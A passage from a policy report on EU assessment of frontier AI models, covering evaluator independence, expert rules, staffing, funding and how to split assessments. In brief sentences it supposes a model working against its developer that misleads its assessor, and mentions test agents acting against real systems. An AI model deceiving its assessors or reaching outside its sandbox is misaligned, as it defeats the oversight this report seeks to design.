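The Office also risks becoming dependent on its contractors. FAR.AI's consortium will produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds. If nobody at the Office understands them well enough to challenge them, the consortium will in effect decide which results count as alarming, although the Commission's name will be on the decision.

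### Funders, former colleagues and access

METR, the best-known non-profit evaluator, depends mainly on donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading developers. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office for work on loss of control. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, several times the value of the AI Office's whole tender.

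Donations make an evaluator less dependent on developers without making it neutral. Many people who fund research on catastrophic AI risks presumably already believe those risks are large, and they might eventually become less willing to fund an organisation that kept finding low risk. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, which is some evidence that it can still reach reassuring conclusions.

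METR also uses developers' models extensively for free. Like the UK AI Security Institute, it relies on access that developers could withdraw. Transluce has negotiated the right to publish a developer's refusals, which helps by making them visible, but only if the evaluator makes requests in the first place.

Staff also move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, both used to work at OpenAI. Former employees know where to look for problems, and Uuk considers experience at a developer an asset. But they may judge old colleagues too kindly, or hope for a job at another developer. OpenAI's arrangements with its four assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

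Commercial evaluators usually depend on developers even more than non-profits do. In September 2026, Anthropic appointed the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator and agreed to pay for its work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither arrangement exists yet.

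With pooled funding, all developers would pay into a common fund and somebody else would choose the evaluator for each model, so no developer could reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. Evaluators would still need access to the models, which only a law or the developer's consent could guarantee.

### Rules for the Commission's experts

Articles 3 and 4 of the implementing regulation that took effect in August 2026 require the European Commission to examine independent experts' links with developers when it appoints them to evaluate a model. In April, Uuk compared the draft rules with those of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The first column below gives the rules as the Commission adopted them.

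| | Experts who evaluate AI models | EMA experts | EFSA experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period that counts | At least the previous 12 months for contracts with developers | Three years for jobs in the industry | Five years |
| Links that count | Shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources; contracts | Jobs, consultancy and advisory roles, including unpaid ones | Investments, jobs, consultancy, advisory roles, research funding, patents and similar rights, and others |
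| Declaration of interests | Compulsory | Compulsory and published | Compulsory and published |

The adopted text addresses some of Uuk's criticisms. He had objected that experts did not have to declare their interests. They now have to do so, and they must also stay independent throughout their appointment. However, Article 3 does not require the Commission to publish the declarations, and it does not mention research funding or advisory roles. The regulation also does not define "resources", which might cover free computing from a developer.

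Two larger differences from Uuk's proposals remain. The Commission only has to take an expert's links into account, so it can appoint someone despite them, and it can choose whether to end an appointment if serious doubts arise. Experts can also go straight from evaluating a developer's model to working for that developer. Uuk wanted a 12-month ban on such moves, so that nobody would be tempted to write a favourable report in the hope of a job.

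In one respect, he asked for looser rules than the Commission adopted. Until August 2028, he would let people go straight from working for a developer to evaluating models, because there are so few qualified candidates. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. This is a sensible response to the shortage, provided that the stricter rule takes effect on time.

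A strict rule against links to developers would currently exclude some of the most experienced organisations. METR works inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI. SecureBio is writing biological tests for the AI Office and also works as an evaluator for Anthropic. The regulation counts contracts with any developer, not just the one whose model is under evaluation. This is sensible because OpenAI might reasonably object to an evaluator who also works inside its main competitor. But if the Commission rejected everyone with such links, it would have to choose largely among people who had never worked inside a leading developer.

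The AI Office could choose experts from a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use a public tender. Developers may object to an expert if they give reasons. To manage conflicts of interest, an evaluation could be divided so that an organisation with links to the developer designs the tests and someone without such links runs them and interprets the results.

The Commission must also check that experts can keep information safe. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security.

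### What EU law allows a private body to decide

Legislators could go further and give a non-profit its own right to enter developers' offices, test their models and publish the results. They probably could not let it decide how much risk is acceptable, because EU law limits the transfer of such powers to private bodies under the Meroni doctrine.

The principle comes from a 1958 ruling by the Court of Justice. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had two private-law bodies in Brussels run a scheme to stabilise scrap metal prices and calculate what each steelmaker had to pay. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. The court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks whose performance it could strictly supervise, but not a wide discretion that allowed others to make policy. The court also objected that the High Authority had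 simply adopted the bodies' figures.

A systemic risk assessment contains work on both sides of this line:

- **Running agreed tests.** A non-profit runs the same hacking exercises a thousand times and reports how often the model succeeds. This is a defined task, and officials can check it.
- **Estimating the risk.** The non-profit concludes that there is a 1 per cent chance of a major attack on hospitals. This involves a lot of expert judgement, but it should cause few problems if the Commission can question the estimate and depart from it.
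- **Accepting the risk.** The non-profit decides that 1 per cent is low enough for the model to stay on the market. This value judgement is the kind of discretion the court had in mind.

In 2014, the court took a more relaxed view when it allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling, a way of betting that prices will fall, in certain emergencies. But the law set detailed conditions for using that power, and ESMA is a public EU agency whose decisions people can challenge in court. The ruling would help the supporters of a new EU agency for AI more than those of a private non-profit.

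The doctrine also provides a practical test for the AI Office's use of contractors. If the Office adopts a consortium's threshold because none of its staff can assess it, its position will be uncomfortably close to the High Authority's. The Commission needs enough experts of its own to challenge outside advice if it is to use that advice lawfully and well.

### Breast implants: a private assessor paid by the manufacturer

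EU product law already gives many private organisations, called notified bodies, the official role of checking that certain products meet legal requirements. National authorities designate these bodies, but the manufacturer usually chooses which one to use and pays it. The AI Act uses them for some high-risk AI systems, though not for general-purpose models. Extending this arrangement to models would be a familiar way to create assessors with a mandate, but the system's best-known failure is a strong reason not to copy it unchanged.

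Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants that the German testing organisation TÜV Rheinland had certified under EU rules since 1997. PIP secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. TÜV inspected the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. TÜV did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested.

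French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that unusually many implants were rupturing. By then, about 300,000 women around the world had received the implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder of aggravated fraud in 2013.

Courts disagreed for years about TÜV's responsibility. In 2017, the Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test the devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent.

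TÜV depended on fees from companies like PIP, which may have made it less suspicious. But the fees cannot be the whole explanation, because the law required little more than TÜV did. Non-profit status would not have been an obvious remedy either, since TÜV Rheinland's parent company belongs to a registered association rather than private investors. PIP could deceive the inspectors because it knew when they would visit and what they would look at.

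An AI developer can influence an assessment without paying the assessors, by approving who they are, limiting which employees they can talk to and selecting the systems they see. METR's broader access at Anthropic makes it harder for the company to prepare what assessors see, because METR's staff can use the company's own tools to investigate questions. EU law requires notified bodies for medical devices to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years. AI would need far more frequent checks. An evaluator can already make a surprise check of any public model by opening an ordinary customer account, but it would need a legal right to inspect internal models without notice.

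## The staff, money and computing that public assessment would need

The AI Office unit that would have to assess the leading models has about 40 people. Assessing all of them would take about 100 people on fairly modest assumptions, or several hundred if the Office examined every risk as deeply as METR and Apollo Research do when working inside the developers. The EU could afford the salaries, but few people with the right skills are both willing and allowed to take the jobs. Computing could also cost more than staff.

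### What the AI Office has now

When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned to eventually employ more than 140 people, according to Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*. That December, *Getting serious about AI rules* by Axel Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the AI Act, counted about 85 staff, only around 30 of whom were working on the Act. The total passed 140 in spring 2026, Pisonero Hernández reports, a few months before the Office gained its enforcement powers.

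Most of these people do other work, such as promoting the use of AI. The two units that matter most here are the regulation and compliance unit and the AI safety unit, which evaluates models. Virkkunen put the safety unit's staff at over 40, mostly technical, in spring 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put it at 36 at the end of July, and Uuk, citing the New York Times, reported about 40 in the autumn. The two units together had 71 people in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

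The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts in the two units during 2027, for technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. These are probably much the same as the 38 posts mentioned in McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). If the Commission filled them all and nobody left, the two units would have about 111 people by the end of 2027. But the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and on its next long-term budget, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them.

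Some of the recruits will also have new duties unrelated to models. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported an earlier plan to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox. Since August, the Office has had to supervise many chatbots and other AI systems under Article 75. In another vacancy notice, the European Commission (2026) seeks an assistant who may help recruit staff for that work.

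The UK AI Security Institute is the obvious comparison. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025) gives the institute's total staff and the AI Office's budget. The institute publishes its current funding and number of technical staff, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced extra money in October.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
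|---|---|---|
| Total staff | Over 140 (spring 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Staff closest to model testing | 36 to just over 40 in the safety unit | More than 100 technical staff |
| Funding | €46.5 million | £66 million a year, plus an additional £120 million |
| Nationality of staff | EU citizens | Almost any, for many technical posts |
| Power to compel developers | Yes | No |

The two budgets are only partly comparable, because the institute spends some of its money on research into solutions and on grants, while the AI Office has to enforce laws. Even so, the institute has at least twice as many people to examine models, none of whom have to prepare fines.

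### Why the Office finds it hard to hire

Recent job advertisements for the AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax on their salaries. This is good pay by most European standards, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. Even the Office's lead scientific adviser would earn a basic salary of about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, according to RegImpact's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI*.

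The EU could easily afford to pay 20 specialists at the AI Office an extra €300,000 a year each, a total of €6 million a year, but its rigid pay scales leave hardly any room for such offers. The British institute can pay more than the civil service normally does.

Recruitment also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The search for the scientific adviser took much longer: applications closed in December 2024, the post was still vacant the following autumn, and the Commission announced Alessandro Abate's appointment only in summer 2026. In the meantime, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, argued against filling the post from inside the Commission. The adviser strongly influences hiring, and they expected other scientists to stay away if the adviser was not well qualified.

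The law excludes many of the most experienced people, because the Commission may hire only EU citizens for these jobs. Most leading developers are American companies, and most of the Americans who have tested models there cannot apply. Informal political pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities also affects hiring. Recruits have to live in Brussels, but European specialists often prefer the United States or cities with more AI companies, such as London and Paris. At least two of the Office's employees moved to the British institute in 2025.

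Another weakness is that the contracts advertised in July last one year at first and six years at most. Someone who joins in 2027 has to leave that post by 2033, when long experience of one developer might be most useful.

Despite these obstacles, the safety unit has recruited researchers from the University of Oxford, Google and the British institute, presumably because some people care more about the work than the salary. But such people may be much harder to find by the sixtieth hire than by the tenth.

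Public bodies also compete with each other for the same people. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* explains that Poland created a single new AI regulator partly because its government thought it wasteful for every sector's regulator to build its own team, and feared that they would bid against each other for a few specialists. The same would happen on a larger scale if the AI Office and 27 member states all tried to test the leading models.

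### The targets that others have proposed

Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025. He based the number on the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, which Virkkunen had promised to expand to 200 people. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* describes a later open letter that made the same comparison and asked for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in the wider team.

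This method has some merit because both teams belong to the same Commission department and bring similar legal cases against some of the same companies. But their workloads could be very different. The Digital Services Act covered about 25 of the largest services in late 2024, while perhaps 5 to 15 developers make the most advanced models, which suggests that the AI team could be smaller. However, it could need more staff per company, because it would have to find out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, which the Digital Services Act team isn't expected to do for the products it oversees.

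Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, because the Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate for its enforcement work. Christoph does not break the number down by task. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter. AI Founders expects the present team to enforce the rules selectively, mostly in response to complaints.

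All these proposals concern enforcement of the present law. If the Office took over the assessment, even 200 people might be too few.

### An estimate based on the work

The number of staff can be worked out from the assessments themselves:

**Staff = models per year × risk categories × person-weeks per category ÷ 44**

A person-week is one person's work for one week, and someone works roughly 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training. Assessing 20 models a year in four risk categories would require about 22 people if each category took 12 person-weeks per model, and about 73 people if it took 40.

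Some of these inputs can be improved. At the 2024 pace, ten developers would release about 33 major models a year. The Code names four risks, but an assessor would also have to cover others, such as threats to fundamental rights. The AI Office's €9.08 million tender has a separate lot for sociotechnical risks, so five categories is a more realistic minimum.

The time needed for each category is much less clear. Three people working for 20 business days, the Code's minimum period for most evaluations, would supply 12 person-weeks. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on one question at Anthropic, with two and a half staff over eleven weeks. Apollo Research's six people will spend about 104 person-weeks at OpenAI in four months. Both groups are doing this work for the first time and also examine the companies' practices, so routine tests of a new model should be quicker. Twelve person-weeks is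 still a rather low estimate, because it assumes good tests already exist and the developer gives access promptly.

Testing is only part of an assessment, so the table below adds the other work to 12 person-weeks of testing. Its inputs are assumptions, except for the number of models and the minimum testing period.

| Work | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 33 models, 5 risks, 12 person-weeks each | 45 |
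| Risk modelling | 4 person-weeks per model and risk | 15 |
| Repeat assessments | One major update per model each year, at a quarter of the original work | 15 |
| Legal work and contact with developers | 8 person-weeks per model | 6 |
| Security and computing | A fixed team | 10 |
| Management and administration | One person for every ten others | 9 |
| **Total** | | **100** |

This is about two and a half times the size of the safety unit, whose staff also have other duties. The next table changes one input at a time.

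| Input | Low value and total staff | High value and total staff |
|---|---|---|
| Person-weeks of testing per risk | 6 weeks: 70 people | 104 weeks: 575 people |
| Models per year | 17 models: 55 people | 50 models: 145 people |
| Risk categories | 4 categories: 85 people | 8 categories: 150 people |
| Major updates per model each year | None: 85 people | 4 updates: 150 people |

The staffing estimate depends most on the depth of testing, which is also the least known input. At METR's figure of 28 person-weeks per risk, the total would be about 180 people. If they did no other work, Pour Demain's 160 people could spend roughly 24 person-weeks on each risk, and Voss's 200 could spend about 31. Before anyone sets a target, the AI Office could carry out two or three complete assessments and record the hours, which would narrow the range far more than another comparison with the Digital Services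 Act.

The number of models would matter just as much if the legal threshold no longer covered only the most advanced ones. Under the same assumptions, assessing 300 new models a year would take about 820 people. A public assessor would therefore need a way to exclude less capable models or assess them much more briefly. Fully assessing five models a year, chosen by the Office, would take about 25 people. The safety unit could probably manage this if it put aside most of its other work.

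The estimate also assumes that the work arrives evenly through the year. Thirty-three models a year is fewer than three a month on average, but if developers released them at random times, about one month in 16 would have six or more. Developers often respond to each other's releases, which makes such months more likely. The Office would need spare staff, or contractors it could call on at short notice, to avoid delaying a model because competing models came out in the same week.

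The British institute's budget of £66 million a year, which includes research and grants, gives a rough idea of the cost. It comes to about £264,000 for each of its roughly 250 employees. At that rate, 100 people would cost about £26 million (roughly €30 million) a year, and 575 would cost about €175 million. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the evaluation of one company. Public assessment would therefore be cheap compared with industry spending.

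### Computing, secure facilities and secret knowledge

The Office would need more computing as well as more staff. An agent may work for hours on one exercise, and assessors have to repeat exercises because results vary. Suppose a set of hacking tests has 200 exercises, the model gets ten attempts at each, and each attempt costs €20. The tests would cost €40,000 for one model. Similar tests for five risks and 33 models would cost €6.6 million a year. If the agents worked ten times as long on each attempt, the cost would be €66 million, more than twice that of the 100 staff.

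Assessors can run many of these tests on the developer's own computers through an API. But for work on a model's weights, such as training it to stop refusing dangerous requests, they need powerful chips, either at the developer's site or in a secure centre elsewhere. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The EU co-owns several supercomputers and could give the AI Office similar priority on them. Hundreds of research groups use these machines, however, so the Office would need a separate, well-guarded part of them before it could safely store a developer's weights there.

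Secure facilities have to prevent theft and stop models from reaching outside systems. To test hacking ability, the Office would need something like the British institute's cyber ranges, with no route to the internet. Even that institute has had agents act against real systems, so ten people for security and computing may be too few, especially if someone has to watch long tests at night.

In biology, an assessor may need to check whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory. Carrying out the most dangerous instructions would be reckless, so specialists usually try harmless substitutes or judge the written answer. This requires knowing which details are correct and which are still hard to find, and some of that knowledge is classified.

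Britain's institute can get such knowledge from other parts of the state. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* lists the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among its partners. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), the minister responsible for AI, likewise told parliament that the institute works with the national security community.

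The Commission has no intelligence service or weapons laboratory, and under the EU treaties national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The AI Office would have to borrow people with security clearance or ask a national body to judge a model's most sensitive answers. France's INESIA would be a good candidate, as it includes the state's cybersecurity agency. A government might refuse to share what it knows with the Office, which might then have to accept a conclusion such as "this answer would help an attacker" without seeing the reasons.

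Non-profit organisations would find this even harder. They can employ former weapons scientists, but only a government can give those people access to current secrets.

### How much of the work AI could do

AI agents can already do much of an assessor's routine work, such as writing and running tests, finding suspicious answers among thousands, and comparing a developer's report with the data behind it. But people still have to negotiate access, decide which scenarios matter and judge whether the tests measured the right thing.

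If AI made 60 per cent of the testing five times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the 12 person-weeks per risk would fall to a little over six, but total staff would fall only from 100 to about 70. Even if the automated part took no time, the total would be about 63.

Developers also use AI to work faster. METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. If this led developers to release models twice as often, the AI Office would need about 130 people even with the faster tests. Automation may therefore help the Office keep up without letting it cut staff.

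The Commission may also be slow to use these tools. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026) reports that a group chaired by a former secretary-general of the Commission thinks efficiency gains depend on administrative change. The group suggests that only two or three departments try AI in sandboxes by the end of 2027. If the AI Office had to wait for the rest of the Commission, it could be using much weaker tools than the companies it oversees.

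The best tools also come from the companies being assessed. If the Office used Claude to mark Claude's answers, Claude would probably miss some of its own mistakes, and a model that was working against its developer might also mislead the assessor. The Office might have to send secret test questions to the developer's computers. A company could also raise its prices or withdraw access during a dispute.

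The new British biosecurity laboratory shows how large dependence on AI developers can become. The government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. This is much less worrying than it would be at the AI Office, because the laboratory's task is to detect biological threats rather than to assess these companies. A public assessor that received two-thirds of its resources from developers would have a strong reason to avoid losing their goodwill.

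The Office could limit the problem by using one company's model to mark another's, or by running an open model on its own computers, though an open model may be less capable. People could also check a random sample of the marking. If an AI marked 2 per cent of the answers wrongly, someone who checked 200 answers at random would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one error. The Office should also pay the normal price for the models it uses, because a developer could threaten to withdraw free access.

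### Who should pay

The AI Office is now funded from the general EU budget, so it does not rely on developers for money. But member states and the European Parliament set that budget and have many other uses for it. A government that disliked a decision against one of its companies could press for cuts. The 40 new posts depend on budgets that politicians have yet to settle, so the Commission cannot yet promise specialists that the jobs will exist next summer.

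Developers could pay a fee instead. The AI Act contains no such fee, so legislators would have to add one. One model is the Digital Services Act, under which the largest platforms and search engines pay the Commission for the cost of supervising them. The Commission bases each company's share largely on its number of users in the EU, and no company has to pay more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide annual net income. A company with a net income of €10 billion, for example, would pay at most €5 million.

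Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions. The law required the Commission to set out its method for counting users in a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule that Parliament and the member states can block, but the Commission had put the method in the fee decisions themselves. The court kept the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this. The judgment left the principle of charging companies intact. Legislators who want a fee for AI developers should put the method in the law itself or follow the prescribed procedure exactly.

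Meta also objected that loss-making companies paid nothing, however many users they had, and that this left others to pay a disproportionate share. This would be a serious flaw in a fee for AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both made losses for years while building some of the most capable models. If the fee had been limited according to profit, Google might have had to pay for the assessment of its loss-making competitors.

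A charge for each assessment would avoid that, but it would be hard on small developers. If 33 assessments cost €30 million, each would cost about €900,000. A company that released three models a year would pay €2.7 million. That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual spending for a company that spends €2 billion, but almost 14 per cent for one that spends €20 million. A charge based on turnover, with a low minimum, would be fairer and quite easy to calculate.

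Fees also make a regulator dependent on the companies it assesses. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its budget from fees, and the evidence that they corrupt drug approval is weak. But there are many medicine makers and only a few leading AI developers. If three companies paid four-fifths of the AI Office's income, losing one could force it to dismiss staff. Legislators could guarantee the Office's budget for several years and use the fees to repay the EU afterwards, so that the Office would not lose money by keeping a model off the market.

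A pooled fund, with an independent administrator who chooses the evaluators, would be particularly useful for paying non-profit and commercial evaluators. They would be more independent mainly because the developer would no longer choose them. The administrator could also keep secret which company's money paid for which evaluation, but this would matter less because evaluators know whose model they are testing.

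If contributions were voluntary, a large developer could still threaten to leave the fund after a bad result, and the companies most in need of scrutiny might never join. A compulsory contribution, collected by the Commission along with any supervisory fee, would solve both problems. The fund's administrator would then have considerable power, because choosing a strict or lenient evaluator could affect the result. Assigning evaluators by lot from a list of qualified organisations would reduce that power, but so few organisations can test the leading models that the list would at first be very short.

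## Dividing one assessment among several bodies

Several bodies can share the five jobs in a systemic risk assessment, and the best division depends on the risk. If a model might help someone obtain a biological weapon, government experts with security clearance should do some of the testing and keep part of the results secret. If many models together might distort an election, independent researchers should lead the work and publish what they find, because the government has an interest in the result.

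### Published proposals

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into designing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. It compares nine audit systems, mostly in the United States, in areas ranging from aviation to company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where accidents could badly harm outsiders, risks were uncertain, checks were expensive, information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market.

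For AI, the study recommends that public bodies or publicly appointed experts carry out the most critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision would examine companies' governance and security and run simpler tests. The study describes how industries divide the work, but it did not measure whether dividing it makes products safer. Aviation is one of its examples of strong public involvement, but the FAA still missed a critical change to the 737 MAX.

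Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, apply similar reasoning to who should write the tests. Public institutes would write those that need classified information. Governments would fund several outside organisations to write tests based on open information, and perhaps require developers to write some too. A public body could also negotiate access to models for outside evaluators, making them less dependent on developers' goodwill.

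Bodies that share the testing need to be able to repeat each other's work. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes a group of independent researchers to keep testing standards up to date. The group would sit within either the scientific panel or the AI Act's advisory forum. One aim is to let an organisation run another's test without rebuilding it.

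The work can also be divided over time. Under the approach in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), companies would at first have to notify the government before training a very advanced model. Later, regulators could require a risk assessment before training, with feedback from independent assessors, and might eventually have to approve the training. This would give testers much more time to prepare. But there is no model to test before training, so the early assessment would rely on predictions.

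*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. A senior employee would have to respond to their findings. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board and, if the board did not resolve them, to a government body. Early experience supports the paper's case for longer assessments. METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved.

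Licensed verification organisations would be less suited to assessing systemic risk. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that lawmakers decide which systems need independent evaluation and that each finding apply only to a defined service. Such findings would suit an agent that manages a hospital's computers, but they could not show whether the underlying model was safe in thousands of other products.

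The EU has not settled these questions. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop includes questions about who could grade embedded evaluators, how to resolve disputes over what they may examine, and when a developer may delay publication.

### Case one: a model that might help someone obtain a biological weapon

Suppose a developer has almost finished a model that knows far more biology than any earlier one. Somebody has to find out whether it would help a malicious user obtain a biological weapon. The jobs could be split like this:

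- **Choosing the risks:** The Code already names this one. The AI Office and government biosecurity experts would choose the scenarios, such as an untrained individual or a well-funded group.
- **Setting the acceptable level:** The Commission would set a limit before anyone saw the results.
- **Producing the evidence:** The developer would run routine tests during training. A non-profit consortium would measure how much the model helps volunteers with harmless substitute tasks, and government experts would run the tests that involve classified knowledge.
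- **Checking the evidence:** AI Office staff who had not designed the tests would repeat a sample of them.
- **Deciding what happens to the model:** The Commission could block or restrict the release, and the developer could still choose to hold the model back.

Legislators would have to change the AI Act before the Commission could set the limit or require its approval for every release.

The next table compares this split with three simpler arrangements. The count of weeks starts on the day the near-final version is ready. All the figures are assumptions except the four weeks of testing, which is the Code's minimum for most evaluations.

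| Step | Developer assesses, AI Office reviews | AI Office assesses | Consortium assesses under public contract | Jobs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging access | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0, because the parties arrange it during training |
| Testing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Risk modelling and report | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Check before release | 0 | 2, by the scientific panel | 2, by the AI Office | 1, by the AI Office |
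| Decision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weeks before release** | **7** | **12** | **13** | **8** |

The present arrangement is the fastest because the outside check comes after release. If the full Model Report arrived three weeks after release and the AI Office needed four weeks to review it, the Office would discover a mistake seven weeks after people had started using the model. The developer could still switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it could not recover copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

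An assessment by the AI Office or a consortium would take only nine weeks if that body also arranged access during training, so speed is a weak reason to prefer the split. A better reason is that no single body has all the necessary knowledge. The developer knows the model, the consortium knows how to test it, and only governments have current classified information about weapons.

Four weeks could be too short for a small team. Stein and colleagues assume that collecting evidence on one threat may take up to a dozen auditors. The AI Office would also have few public procedures to copy for the volunteer study. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found such studies only in the EU's Code and a British document from 2024.

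The split depends on each body getting the right information in time:

| When | Information | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Several months before release | The model's expected abilities and release date | AI Office and all testers |
| Before testing | The acceptable level of risk | Developer and all testers |
| First day of testing | Access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, including its written reasoning | Consortium and government experts |
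| During testing | Answers that may reveal classified knowledge | Government experts only |
| End of testing | All results, including those of abandoned tests | AI Office |
| After release | Attempts at misuse and new ways around the safeguards | AI Office |

The developer needs to know what went wrong, but it should not see the secret test questions.

The *Code of Practice* provides some early warning by requiring developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. However, this estimate is part of the developer's Safety and Security Framework, which a new signatory can send to the AI Office as late as one week before release.

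Disagreements are likely. Suppose the developer finds its model barely helps untrained volunteers, while the consortium finds that it helps them a lot. The teams would first compare their methods, since the developer may have tested a version with more safeguards. If that did not explain the difference, a third team could repeat the disputed part, which might add two weeks to the timetable. The Commission would then decide, and if the evidence was still unclear, it could allow only verified research institutions to use the model while testing continued.

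The scientific panel could alert the AI Office to the dispute, but the rules published on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority for an alert, so one expert could not send it alone. The consortium's contract should therefore let its members attach a dissenting opinion to the report.

Who answers for a mistake also depends on the arrangement. At present it is mainly the developer. If the AI Office did the assessment, the Commission would have to answer for it to the European Parliament and the courts. The Commission would still be responsible if it hired a consortium, although it could hold the consortium to its contract. If the assessment were split, the developer would answer for incomplete data, each testing team for departing from the agreed method, and the Commission for the limit and the decision. These responsibilities need to be in writing before testing starts, because the bodies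 could otherwise blame each other. Whatever the arrangement, the developer should remain liable to people its model harms.

### Case two: many models and one election

Suppose five million people can vote in a national election, and many of them ask one of ten popular chatbots how and when to vote. Wrong answers from each chatbot cause 2,000 people to miss the election. Each developer might find this acceptable, since it is only 0.04 per cent of voters. Together, however, the chatbots keep 20,000 people from voting, which could change a close result if most of them support the same party. Ten separate assessments could all be accurate and still miss this combined effect. If society were willing to accept 5,000 such cases in total, an equal split would allow each chatbot 500.

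Developers also lack access to much of the evidence. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) traces harm through five stages: someone develops an AI capability, people get access to it, someone uses it, an initial harm follows, and this leads to wider damage. In the paper's election example, someone uses AI to make fake media, voters believe it, and this causes political instability or an election result that misrepresents what people want. A developer may notice someone producing fake videos, but platforms can measure how far the videos spread, and researchers can ask voters whether they believed them.

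*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) supports dividing the work along these lines. It gives developers the main responsibility for testing what their systems can do, and describes governments, civic groups and other outsiders as often best placed to evaluate effects on society. Stein and colleagues add that such evaluations need social scientists and may need anonymised data on how people use the models.

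The times below are assumptions. They cover a first comparison of the chatbots' answers, without data on how many people saw them.

| | Developers assess, AI Office reviews | AI Office assesses | Consortium assesses under public contract | Jobs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a first comparison | 13 weeks: 5 for separate tests, 8 to reconcile the reports | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Main advantage | Developers know their own users | Can demand data from every developer | Independent of governments and developers | Independent findings and compulsory access to data |
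| Main weakness | Nobody measures the total effect | Officials judge political information | Depends on the Commission for data and permission to publish | Many bodies to coordinate |
| Who settles a disagreement | Each developer for its own model, nobody for the total | The Commission | The consortium on findings, the Commission on action | Researchers publish competing analyses; each authority decides on its own action |
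| Who answers for a mistake | Each developer for its own model, nobody for the total | The Commission | The consortium for its findings, the Commission for acting on them | Researchers for findings, each authority for its decisions |

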